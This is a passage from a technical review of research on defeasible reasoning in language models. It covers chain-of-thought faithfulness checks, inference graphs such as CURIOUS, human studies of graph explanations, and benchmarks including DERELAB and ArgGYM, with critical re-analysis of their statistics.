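*NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to questions that come with a set of facts. It also alters the facts to estimate which ones the model relied on for each step. A logic solver and a language-model judge then score whether each step is grounded (it follows from all the facts supplied), valid (it follows from the facts the model relied on) and useful (it helps to reach the answer).

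Suppose a model is given the facts that a glass landed on a pillow and that it was in a bedroom. The model writes that the landing was soft, but altering the facts shows that it relied on the bedroom. The step is then grounded but not valid, because being in a bedroom does not make a landing soft. A check for contradictions would miss this error. Comparing the step with the facts the model relied on catches it and so connects the logic to faithfulness, but the comparison is only as good as the estimate of what the model relied on. On three sets of questions, NSF-CoT outperformed methods that only change the text or monitor behaviour.

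*VeriCoT* (Feng et al., 2026) also translates each step, and it writes out in plain language the premises the step depends on so that a person can reject a bad one. On problems in logic, law and biomedicine, the result of the check strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct. The check is therefore useful for deciding which answers to trust, even if the steps had no part in producing those answers.

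A model can give a correct answer with flawed reasoning. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) reports an evaluation in which people read chains of thought from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, only in cases where its answer was correct. They judged the reasoning correct in 72% of these cases. The figure was 85% for a system that adds commonsense statements to the problem and can pass it to a solver. The paper calls these figures faithfulness, but the readers judged only whether the reasoning was correct.

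Translation is a weak point of all such systems. According to *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), the two most common errors with a small Qwen model were symbols the solver could not read and relations with the wrong number of terms. The second error occurs, for example, when one formula applies "fell" to a glass alone and another applies it to a glass and a pillow. A solver will reject such formulas, but it cannot detect when a well-formed formula differs in meaning from the original sentence. It may then report a contradiction that isn't in the text or miss one that is.

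### Why consistent statements can be false

If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false. But statements that are consistent with each other can all be false. A system can even be consistent by denying everything. The rule "if it is a dog, it has a tail" is violated only if something is a dog and has no tail, so a system that denied that a poodle was a dog would not violate it. Kassner and colleagues added rules to BeliefBank that run in the opposite direction, partly to discourage such denials.

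Repair tends to make a system's beliefs more accurate when most of them are right and the mistakes are isolated, as with the pine. It can make them less accurate when many beliefs support a wrong conclusion. The model behind BeliefBank correctly held that a rat is not a cat. It also held that rats catch mice and have tails, each of which weakly suggested that a rat is a cat. Together, these beliefs outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a feline, so the solver changed the model's belief to "a rat is a cat".

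Repetition alone can have the same effect. In the worked case with "it broke" at 0.85, suppose the model adds "if it landed on something soft, it stayed whole", with weight 0.3, and the system identifies a pillow as soft. Keeping "it broke" now violates both rules, and their combined weight of 1.1 exceeds 0.85, so the solver drops it. The outcome is right here, but the two rules state the same reason in different words, and a false rule stated twice would gain weight in the same way.

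### Why a repaired explanation may go unused

BeliefBank and REFLEX leave the language model itself unchanged. In REFLEX, the solver picks the answer from the repaired graph, so the graph correctly shows how the whole system chose it. Kassner and colleagues call the explanations faithful in this sense. But the graph does not show why the language model generated the claim that spiders give live birth, and the model would presumably generate it again if asked outside the system.

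The same is true of systems that compute a decision from arguments. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) presents a system that was about as accurate as direct prompting and chain of thought. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes one argument at a time from a discussion among several simulated experts and recomputes the outcome. This identifies the arguments that decided the result, which is useful to someone who wants to contest it, but it does not reveal what made the models write those arguments.

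The repaired text is less certain to affect the answer when it goes back to a language model that then gives the answer, because the model can still answer straight from the question, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls a shortcut. One can block the shortcut by hiding the question while the model answers, so that only the written reasoning can inform it, and compare the result with its normal answer. In BeliefBank, the text did affect the answers. The model answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt reminded it that swallows are not fish. When the prompt wrongly stated that a poodle is not a mammal, the model no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

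Repairing a post-hoc explanation cannot change the answer, and it may make the explanation less faithful. In the earlier example, a model relied on two conflicting rules about the glass and reported both. If a solver deletes one of them, the explanation makes more sense, but an auditor who reads it will no longer learn about the conflict that produced the answer.

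## Whether inference graphs improve defeasible reasoning

An inference graph that doesn't repeat or contradict itself may still not help anyone answer the question. In 2021, Madaan and colleagues tested generated graphs, first on people and then on a small trained classifier. With graphs, accuracy was 20 percentage points higher for people and about 2 to 4 points higher for the classifier. Much of the gain for people probably came from how the researchers chose the questions.

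### Graphs as hints for people

The human study started from 2,000 questions that Rudinger et al. had put to three judges each in 2020. Madaan and colleagues took all 255 questions that the majority had got wrong and added 255 that it had got right, so accuracy without graphs was 50% by construction. Twelve crowd workers then answered these 510 questions, three to a question, with a graph beside each one.

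The workers saw only four of the eight nodes: one background event, the new fact, one mediator and the hypothesis. The researchers had removed the rest because many nodes repeated each other and because people found chains of positive influence easier to follow.

| Questions | Accuracy in 2020, without graphs | Accuracy in 2021, with graphs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| SOCIAL | 62.8% | 81.4% |
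| ATOMIC | 41.8% | 65.7% |
| All 510 | 50.0% | 69.8% |

The workers also rated the graphs. A majority called the graph helpful for 47% of the questions, relevant but not helpful for 25%, and irrelevant or misleading for 11%. There was no majority for the remaining 17%. About half of the workers who found the graphs useful said the mediator was the most helpful part. In the glass example, the mediator would be an event such as the soft landing. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that a graph may have led workers to the answer or only reinforced a view they already held.

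### What a second attempt would have changed

No new group answered the 510 questions without graphs. The 50% comes from the 2020 judges, and half of the questions were included because those judges got them wrong. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, such as two careless judges out of three. A new group would get some of these questions right without graphs, so accuracy should rise even if the graphs don't help.

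The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. With graphs, the workers got 113 of the 255 earlier failures right. An overall accuracy of 69.8% means 356 correct answers, so they must have got 243 of the earlier successes right again and 12 wrong. But the pool contains every failure and only about one in seven of the successes. If workers lost successes at the same rate across all 2,000 questions, they would lose

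12 × 1,745 / 255 ≈ 82.

The net gain would then be 113 − 82 = 31 questions, which would raise accuracy on the full set from 87.3% to about 88.8%. This estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates from only 12 losses, and chance alone could explain a gain of that size. It also assumes the new workers were as good as the old ones. If they were less careful, the graphs helped more than estimated.

Madaan and colleagues report a highly significant improvement (p < 0.000001). Their test compares the 113 gains with the 12 losses and assumes that, if graphs had no effect, answers would change equally often in both directions. That assumption fails when half the questions were previously answered incorrectly. A better experiment would randomly assign new workers to answer the same questions with or without graphs.

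### How CURIOUS uses a graph

The classifier is part of a system called CURIOUS, which Madaan and colleagues describe in *Think about it!* It answers a question in five steps:

1. The T5-11B generator draws an inference graph from the premise, the hypothesis and the new fact.
2. A corrector like the one in MERCURIE, but working without written comments, rewrites the graph.
3. RoBERTa-base, which has about 124 million parameters, converts the question and the nodes into lists of numbers. Call these h_Q for the question and h_v for each node v.
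4. A small network, here called the node gate, gives each of five nodes a weight p_v. The five are the two contextualizers, the two mediators and the opposite situation. The weights add up to 1, and the system combines the nodes into a single representation of the graph, h_G = Σ p_v E_v(h_v), where each E_v is another small network.
5. A graph gate weighs the graph against the question, giving p_G E_G(h_G) + p_Q E_Q(h_Q). A final layer uses the result to choose "strengthens" or "weakens".

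In the glass example, the node gate might give most of its weight to "it lands on a stone floor". The graph gate would then set how much weight this contrast gets relative to the question.

CURIOUS does not use the graph's edges, so the graph gives it five phrases with known roles. A graph convolutional network, which passes information between connected nodes, was less accurate on all three sets of questions, perhaps because it spread errors from bad nodes to good ones. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that the edges helped.

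### How much the graphs added

| | ATOMIC | SNLI | SOCIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, published in 2020 | 78.3% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| No graph, run for comparison with CURIOUS | 78.0% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| Uncorrected graph added as text | 78.8% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| Corrected graph added as text | 79.5% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| CURIOUS without the corrector | 78.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| CURIOUS | 80.2% | 85.6% | 88.6% |

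CURIOUS beat the published baseline by 1.9, 4.0 and 2.4 points. Madaan and colleagues also counted how many answers changed between a run without graphs and CURIOUS, and these counts give the accuracies in the second row. CURIOUS beat that run by 2.1, 3.0 and 1.0 points. Simply adding the corrected graph as text gave slightly worse results on SOCIAL than using no graph.

Correction added 1.7, 1.8 and 0.4 points. The paper's full list of results gives slightly higher accuracies without the corrector on ATOMIC and SOCIAL, which would reduce the gains there from 1.7 to 1.3 points and from 0.4 to 0.2 points.

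The generator has almost 90 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, so the larger model's knowledge may have helped the classifier regardless of format. To test whether the graph format helped, the researchers would have needed to give the classifier free-text hints from the same generator.

CURIOUS also got some questions wrong that the classifier without graphs had got right:

| | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
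|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | 294 | 207 |
| SNLI | 124 | 68 |
| SOCIAL | 398 | 302 |

The graphs may not have caused all these changes, because retraining a classifier usually changes some answers in both directions. Retraining probably caused the 42% of mistakes in the error analysis where the classifier gave a good graph little weight, since such a graph is unlikely to have caused the mistake. Bad graphs could have caused the other 58%.

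The system's lower reliance on graphs for "weakens" came from the graph gate, which typically put nearly all its weight on one option. The average entropy of its weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, was 0.08. Weights of 98% and 2% would give about that value, while an even split would give 0.69.

The lower reliance may be weak evidence of how useful the graphs were for weakeners. The graph gate sets the weights from both the question and the graph, so it could have learned to recognise likely weakeners and handle them through the question branch. The gate would then already be doing part of the classification.

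The node gate gave the most weight to the opposite situation and less to the mediators, which the human judges had preferred. *Think about it!* suggests that this difference arises because people and machines use different information. But the judges never saw the opposite situation, so they could not have chosen it.

### Do correct graphs show that the system used them?

Madaan and colleagues argue that CURIOUS is faithful to its graphs because correct graphs tend to accompany correct answers. The graph was correct for 82% of the right answers and 42% of the wrong ones. They reason that a strong correlation implies that the model used the graph.

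Differences in question difficulty could produce the same correlation even if the model didn't use the graphs. Suppose there are 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. The generator produces a good graph for 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. A classifier without access to the graphs answers 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly.

| | Right answers | With a good graph | Wrong answers | With a good graph |
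|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 760 | 684 | 40 | 36 |
| Hard | 80 | 24 | 120 | 36 |
| Total | 840 | 708 (84%) | 160 | 72 (45%) |

This is close to the reported 82% and 42%, although the graphs had no influence on the answers.

The 42% is also a poor estimate for wrong answers in general. It comes from the 50 cases in the error analysis, all of which the classifier without graphs had answered correctly. It excludes questions that both systems got wrong, which are probably harder on average.

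Changing the graph while keeping the question the same would show whether CURIOUS uses the graph, because the question's difficulty would stay constant. If CURIOUS does use it, its answer should change more often after an edit that reverses the graph's meaning than after a rewording that preserves it.

*Breaking the Chain* reports experiments of this kind on 12 newer models with up to 235 billion parameters. The models wrote checklists, scoring rubrics, database queries or program traces before answering, and the researchers then edited these structures. When models checked factual claims, their answers matched their own checklists in about 72% of cases on average, but matched both the original checklist and the edited one in only about 49%. The drop was 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks.

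The largest drop came when Qwen3-235B, the biggest model, predicted the output of short programs. Its answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. The model could work out the output from the program, so it did not need the trace. CURIOUS could likewise bypass its graph, since it also has the question. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness with causal graphs, which Qwen3.5-27B followed much less often when it could also read the original facts.

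Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. If this holds for inference graphs, repairing a bad graph will help less than damaging a good one will hurt. However, the researchers could correct a structure only where the model had made a mistake, so the corrections were probably tested on harder questions.

### Generated graphs in newer models

CURIOUS dates from a time when researchers trained a small classifier for each task. Newer language models can draw a graph and answer the question themselves. *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind on 212 questions from WIQA, the source of the eight-node layout. The models had to predict whether a change would make an outcome more or less likely, without seeing the passages that normally accompany the questions.

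The edges do matter in this system. A language model proposes effects of the change, then effects of those effects, and keeps the ones most relevant to the outcome. It also rates each edge by estimating whether the effect would change if the cause were removed or reversed. A program then multiplies the signs along each path. For example, a pillow makes a soft landing more likely (+1), and a soft landing makes breakage less likely (−1), so the path counts as evidence that the pillow makes breakage less likely.

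Paths can disagree. A pillow might also make the glass roll off onto the floor, which makes breakage more likely. If the model gives both links on the soft-landing path a confidence of 0.9, the path has a weight of 0.81. With 0.8 for each link, the rolling path has a weight of 0.64. The program adds up the weights on each side, W⁺ and W⁻, and calculates its confidence from them and the number of paths, n:

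|W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × log(1 + n).

Here this is about 0.13. When the confidence is too low, the language model decides after reading a summary of the paths.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 50.0% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.1% | 37.7% | 65.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 44.3% | 54.7% | 60.4% |

The graph system did better than free-text reasoning with all three models, but the comparison is weak. Always answering "less" would score 53.3%, and four of the six results without a causal graph are below that. If all of Mistral's direct answers were one of the two options, reversing them would score 68.9%, more than it scored with the graph. It may have misinterpreted the wording of the questions. The graph system handles words such as "less" and "not" in a separate step, which could explain much of its advantage.

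The scores also use the best of several attempts, which inflates accuracy when there are only two options. Llama's 67.9% was the highest result among 12 settings Lan and colleagues tried, apparently on the same questions. But even the worst setting scored 62.3%, so the choice of settings cannot explain all of Llama's gain.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chains to Graphs*, trained a larger model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, to write its reasoning as a graph before answering. GPT-4o had generated graphs for about 10,000 training questions, and the researchers kept only the graphs that led to the correct answer. Average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 43.3% to 61.0%.

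The trained model's gain is measured against the same model before training, so it combines the effect of the graph format with the effect of learning from GPT-4o's reasoning. Training another copy on the same reasoning written as ordinary text would separate the two effects. The gain was also uneven. On AR-LSAT, a set of logic problems from law-school admission tests, accuracy rose only from 31.3% to 31.7%. GPT-5.1's reported accuracy on mathematics questions was 39%, less than half that of the older GPT-4o, which raises doubts about how well the test measured the comparison models.

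### Graphs compared with text for human readers

Recent studies of people have better controls. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student used one of four formats and had to find the faulty step if the solution was wrong.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found |
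|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students did best with the graph, but their verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of students given interactive text, which had the same colours, problem summary and step-by-step controls. The 12-point gain over plain text therefore cannot all be attributed to the graph. Finding the faulty step is a more informative measure than verdict accuracy because 90% of the solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have given more correct verdicts than any group did.

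In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the format of an argument but not its content. GPT-5.4 generated an argument for a given answer, and 204 participants saw it either as an interactive graph or as text with headings and bullet points. They answered each question, read the argument and could then revise their answer. For 5 of the 15 questions, the argument supported a wrong answer.

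On verbal reasoning problems, such as working out the order of seven objects, participants with graphs accepted wrong answers 14.4 percentage points less often and replaced them with the correct answer 12.7 points more often. The advantage came from the hard questions, where these differences were 19.9 and 18.2 points. On visual pattern puzzles, participants with graphs corrected wrong answers 23.3 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph made people translate shapes into statements while keeping the picture in mind.

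The advantage on verbal problems appears only when the model is wrong. A combined measure of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones rose by 5.7 points on the hard questions, which was not statistically significant. Since a third of the model's answers in this study were wrong, the overall benefit would probably be smaller with a more accurate model. These problems also have solutions that new facts can't overturn, so they are only indirect evidence about defeasible reasoning.

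Participants rated graphs lower for satisfaction and usability on the verbal problems, where graphs helped, and rated them more helpful than text on the visual puzzles, where graphs did harm. So although workers in the 2021 study called 47% of the graphs helpful, their ratings are weak evidence that those graphs improved anyone's answers.

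## Written reasoning on defeasible problems in current models

CURIOUS answered with the help of a graph, but most current models reason in ordinary text. Studies disagree about whether this helps with defeasible questions. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting made 14 of the 18 better models less accurate. On two 2026 benchmarks, *DERELAB* and *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues), a model usually did better with its thinking mode on than off.

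### Birds fly, penguins do not

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on generics. These are sentences such as "birds fly", which state a general rule without "all" or "most" and allow exceptions. The researchers took 20 patterns of inference from the literature on non-monotonic logic. One is called the Penguin Principle:

| | Sentence | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Birds fly. | Gen(A; C) |
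| Premise | Penguins don't fly. | Gen(B; ¬C) |
| Premise | All penguins are birds. | ∀x (B(x) → A(x)) |
| Premise | Tweety is a penguin. | B(t) |
| Premise | Tweety is a bird. | A(t) |
| Conclusion | Tweety doesn't fly. | ¬C(t) |

Gen(A; C) means that things of kind A typically have property C. Birds typically fly and penguins typically don't, so the two generics conflict over Tweety, who is a penguin. The generic about penguins takes precedence because it is more specific. In another pattern, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither generic is more specific, so nothing follows about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

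Each pattern had 20 questions about real kinds and 20 about invented ones such as "zarpies". The model had to say whether one could "defeasibly infer" the conclusion. The reference answers are experts' judgements from the literature, and ordinary people sometimes draw different conclusions.

In one condition, the model could write only "yes" or "no". In another, it had to explain its reasoning first. Kirkpatrick and Sterken compared the two on 15 uncontroversial patterns. Eighteen models scored above 75% with one-word answers, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered their accuracy by 11.14 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.74. The effect varied greatly:

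| Model | Accuracy with one-word answers | Change with chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9% | −18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1% | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | −41.5 |

The average covers only models that did well without reasoning, and these had less room to improve. The other ten models gained about 9 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from two Code Llama models that started far below chance.

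Some of the largest losses may not reflect a loss of reasoning ability. The correct answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always said "yes" would score about 80%. Llama 2 Chat 13B and 70B scored 79.9% and 78.1% with one-word answers, so they may have been saying "yes" almost every time. Each lost about 41 points with written reasoning. Without these two, the better models still fall by about 7 points on average.

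### Errors in the written reasoning

Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers and found four common errors. The models treated any exception to a generic as a counterexample, and they required deductive proof when the question asked for a defeasible inference. They also rejected acceptable generics on statistical grounds, and they sometimes wrote sensible steps followed by a conclusion that did not fit them.

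In one question, the premises are that hummingbirds drink nectar, Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, Frank doesn't drink nectar, and Henry is quick. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar and that his quickness is irrelevant. It then wrote that Frank's case makes the inference "defeasible – meaning it could be false", and answered "no". The model misunderstood the question, which was whether one could infer defeasibly that Henry drinks nectar.

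The researchers propose two explanations, which can both be true. Deliberation may lead a model to overanalyse a question that it would otherwise get right, as happens to people on some tasks. Or the written reasoning may reveal that the model never properly learned the difference between a default and an exceptionless rule.

To examine the second possibility, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked models whether conclusions "deductively follow". "David has a tail" does not deductively follow from "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", because David may be an exception. Across the 28 models, about 75% of answers to such questions were that the conclusion did follow. The share was almost the same when the premise began with "all". This suggests that many models ignored the difference, but a tendency to say "yes" to everything would produce the same result. Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge that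 some models may have had this tendency.

A model can misread a generic and still answer correctly. In the paper's example, GPT-4 interprets "Snerfs are happy" as meaning that all snerfs are happy and "Quandles are not happy" as meaning that no quandles are. It finds a contradiction and correctly answers that one cannot infer that snerfs who are quandles are happy.

### Revising an answer after new evidence

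*DERELAB* presents facts one at a time in a conversation, rather than all at once as the generics study does, and has the model answer again after each one. A program first builds a graph of rules and facts, then turns its links into sentences. It uses invented words such as "Kitylu" for the things in the graph, because a model could answer a question about penguins from memory.

A solver then determines the correct answer by following the paths from a thing to the property in question. Facts about the thing itself override anything it inherits from its class. If two inherited paths conflict, the solver uses the one through the more specific class. If neither class is more specific, the answer is "unknown". The answers are therefore certain under these rules, but the researchers did not test whether people would resolve the conflicts the same way.

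Suppose a model reads that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. Asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium, it says "yes". It then reads that the Zibber is an exception, so the solver's answer changes to "no".

The researchers wanted to know whether models have a confirmation bias, meaning that they accept evidence for their current answer more readily than evidence against it. They therefore took the turns on which a model had just answered "yes" and computed

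bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts.

A model that keeps saying "yes" whatever it learns has a gap of 1, and one that handles both kinds of fact equally well has a gap of 0. These are some of the results for default rules:

| Model | After supporting facts | After defeating facts | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 |
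| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote no reasoning because the instructions allowed only a one-word answer. With thinking on, its gap almost disappeared. Most of the change came from higher accuracy after defeating facts, but about a seventh came from lower accuracy after supporting facts. On the harder class hierarchies, accuracy after facts that should make no difference rose from 68.3% to 93.9%, so the model had not simply become more likely to change its answer.

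Gemma 4 31B had a small gap without thinking, whereas GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had almost the same gap as Qwen3-32B with thinking off. But on questions about properties inherited through a hierarchy of classes, GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect, with a gap of 0.003. Its poor result on default rules therefore needs a more specific explanation than a general inability to revise.

### When the label and the answer disagree

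For default rules, the model also had to label each new fact as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening but gave the correct new answer after only 20.3% of them. For at least 75% of these facts, it labelled the change correctly and still got the answer wrong. *DERELAB* calls this pattern "know-but-don't-output" and describes such models as still answering "yes".

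The two responses need not contradict each other, because a fact can weaken a hypothesis without overturning it, as the pillow does. In DERELAB, a weakening fact always changes the solver's verdict, but the models' instructions did not include this rule.

GPT-5-mini may also have answered "unknown" in many of these cases. Where the correct answer changed over a series of facts, the model ended up wrongly repeating its first answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1, so it is unlikely to have kept answering "yes". Answering "unknown" where the solver's answer was "no" would be wrong by the solver's rules, but it would not repeat the earlier answer. Counting the model's "unknown" answers would settle whether this happened.

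The order of the questions also matters. Normally the model gave its answer first and then labelled the new fact. The researchers reversed this for six models, not including GPT-5-mini. The table shows four of them, all without thinking:

| Model | Defeating facts labelled "weakening", answer first | The same, label first | Bias gap, answer first | Bias gap, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.0% | 26.4% | 0.088 | 0.082 |
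| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 41.4% | 0.670 | 0.816 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.2% | 28.8% | −0.007 | 0.259 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 34.9% | 0.597 | 0.840 |

The paper offers two interpretations of this. Answering first may act as a scaffold that helps the model judge the effect of the new fact. Or the model may choose a label to match the answer it has already given, since a model that has just changed its answer to "no" can easily add "weakening". The second interpretation fits Gemma 4 31B, which usually revised its answer correctly. It explains less about Qwen3-32B, which labelled 80% of the defeating facts correctly but revised its answer correctly after only 31% of them.

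On either interpretation, a label that comes after the answer is poor evidence of the model's knowledge when it answered, and GPT-5-mini's 95.4% may be too high for the same reason. This order can also hide a bias, as it did with Gemma 4 26B, which showed one only when the label came first.

### Problems with several interacting arguments

ArgGYM uses ASPIC+, a formal system for building arguments and settling conflicts between them. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* distinguishes strict rules, which guarantee their conclusions, from defeasible rules, which only support them. When arguments conflict, explicit preferences often determine which one prevails.

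Deveci and colleagues made twelve tasks from this system and wrote programs to generate the problems. In six of the tasks, the model analyses a set of arguments or puts a description into formal terms. It may have to trace the support for a claim, find what defeats it, or predict which claims a new fact will affect. In the other six, the model has to change the arguments to reach a given result. For example, it could add that the pillow had slid away, so that the claim that the glass broke stands again.

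An argumentation engine, a program that computes which claims stand, checks the answers. When a problem asks the model for a change, the engine applies it and recomputes the result, so the answer does not have to match a stored solution. ARGUS, by contrast, uses an algorithm to find such changes. Deveci and colleagues checked their engine by comparing its stored results with those of a separately written engine, and the two agreed in all 11,400 evaluations.

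The benchmark has 1,440 problems at 15 levels, with more complicated structures at the higher levels. A model succeeds only if it fulfils the whole task. Thinking helped the medium-sized and larger models but made almost no difference to the smallest:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Levels 1–5, on | Levels 11–15, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.1% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
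| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.5% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.4% | 22.4% | 40.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17.8% | 26.1% | 42.5% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% | 27.3% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.5% | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |

The best models that Deveci and colleagues tested through hosted services did much better. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 82.4% of problems at its highest reasoning effort and 61.5% at its lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 62.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0%. The researchers did not test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

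Even with thinking on, success fell sharply at the higher levels, partly because a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. In one task, the model has to decide the status of several claims. Qwen3.5 27B got 72.5% of these problems completely right at levels 1–5 but only 10.0% at levels 11–15. Its score with partial credit fell much less, from 95.1 to 84.5 out of 100. Errors were more common for claims that depended on longer chains of support.

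More reasoning sometimes reduced success. Qwen3.8 27B's overall success rate rose from 28.4% at low reasoning effort to 39.2% at the highest. But it fell from 50.8% to 11.7% on a task where the model had to make the opposite of a given claim prevail and could add strict rules. Strict rules allow shorter solutions, and the benchmark rejects any answer more than twice as long as the shortest on record, so some of the drop may come from answers that worked but were too long.

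### What training on these problems changed

The engine can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on newly generated problems, with thinking on. Its success rate on problems kept out of training rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The model also improved at levels 13–15, from 6.2% to 38.4%, although it had trained only on levels 1–12.

Most of the gain came from tasks in which the model changes the arguments, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. Success on the analysis tasks rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. The model evidently improved much more at finding changes that work than at working out what a given set of arguments implies.

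Training helped only a little on questions in ordinary language. Accuracy on Rudinger et al.'s dataset of strengtheners and weakeners rose from 82.4% to 84.4%, partly because the trained model more often gave a readable answer. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points on a set of questions about defaults and exceptions. Training made no difference on Belief-R, a test of whether models withdraw earlier conclusions. The model almost never withdrew one when new evidence required it, before or after training. These results come from a single training run.

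Performance on DEFREASING, another benchmark for default reasoning, also barely changed, from 70.0% before training to 70.2% after. Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown introduced it in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (2025), where they tested 12 models on five default rules. The benchmark concerns generics and the properties that kinds inherit, so it is closer to the questions about birds and penguins. Deveci and colleagues compared 12 model settings on both benchmarks and found a rank correlation of −0.38. With so few settings, this is weak evidence that the abilities conflict, but it suggests that success on one benchmark does not reliably predict success on the other.

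### Why the results disagree

One possible reason is that the models in the generics study, which date from 2023 and 2024, had no training in long reasoning and wrote out steps only because they were prompted to. The results for Qwen3-32B show that trained reasoning can greatly improve how a model handles defaults. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since both versions of GPT-4o improved with a prompted chain of thought, while Qwen3.5 4B almost never withdrew a conclusion on Belief-R even with thinking on. A better test would compare one model's performance on the generics questions with one-word answers, with a prompted chain of thought and with thinking on.

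The problems also differ in how many steps they require. Applying the Penguin Principle takes a single inference, and the best models already answered about 96% of the generics questions correctly without reasoning, so written reasoning could add little and could introduce mistakes. In ArgGYM, whether one argument defeats another can depend on whether a third has already defeated the first, so the model has to keep track of intermediate results. This helps explain the gains on ArgGYM, but not why several models lost more than 10 points on single inferences.

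Those losses may have occurred because the models treated a default as a rule without exceptions. Without written reasoning, a model may answer "yes" about Henry. If it first writes that all hummingbirds drink nectar and then that Frank does not, it has contradicted itself and may conclude that nothing follows. The newer benchmarks make this mistake less likely. DERELAB's instructions explain that a rule holds unless information about a particular object contradicts it, and ASPIC+ distinguishes strict from defeasible rules. The chain-of-thought prompt in the generics study did not explain what "defeasibly infer" meant.

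The more convincing explanation is therefore that the gains come from the need for intermediate results and the losses from misreading the question. Researchers could easily test whether misreading causes the losses by adding a definition to the generics prompt. Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave some models solved examples, which helped many of the weaker models, but they did not combine the examples with a chain of thought.

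### Leaving conflicts to a solver

Another remedy for misread defaults is to have a program apply the exceptions. LLM-ASPIC+, a 2026 system by Fang and colleagues, takes this approach to conflicts. According to Deveci and colleagues, a language model first connects the problem to the formal system and reasons about it, and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts.

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) gives a solver a larger role. The model translates the problem into answer set programming, a logic language that can express rules that apply unless something is known to block them. A solver runs the program and reports errors, which the model uses to correct it. The average relative improvement over the baseline models was 52%, which would take a model from 50% to 76%. This figure covers various kinds of problem, not just defaults. The paper attributes most of the gain to the correction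 loop, which worked even better when the model also had a short guide to the language.

A solver applies exceptions reliably, but only if the model has written the rule to allow them. Suppose the model writes "birds fly" as a strict rule and adds that Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly. The program is then inconsistent, and the model can correct the rule when the solver reports the contradiction. If the problem mentions no flightless bird, the program runs normally, and the mistake goes unnoticed until someone adds one, such as a penguin.

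## Why intermediate steps can help without being a true account

Written steps can mislead a model that misreads a question, but they can also help a model that has to keep track of intermediate results. They help because of how language models compute, even if the text isn't a true account of how the model reached its answer.

### Five updates with and without a written record

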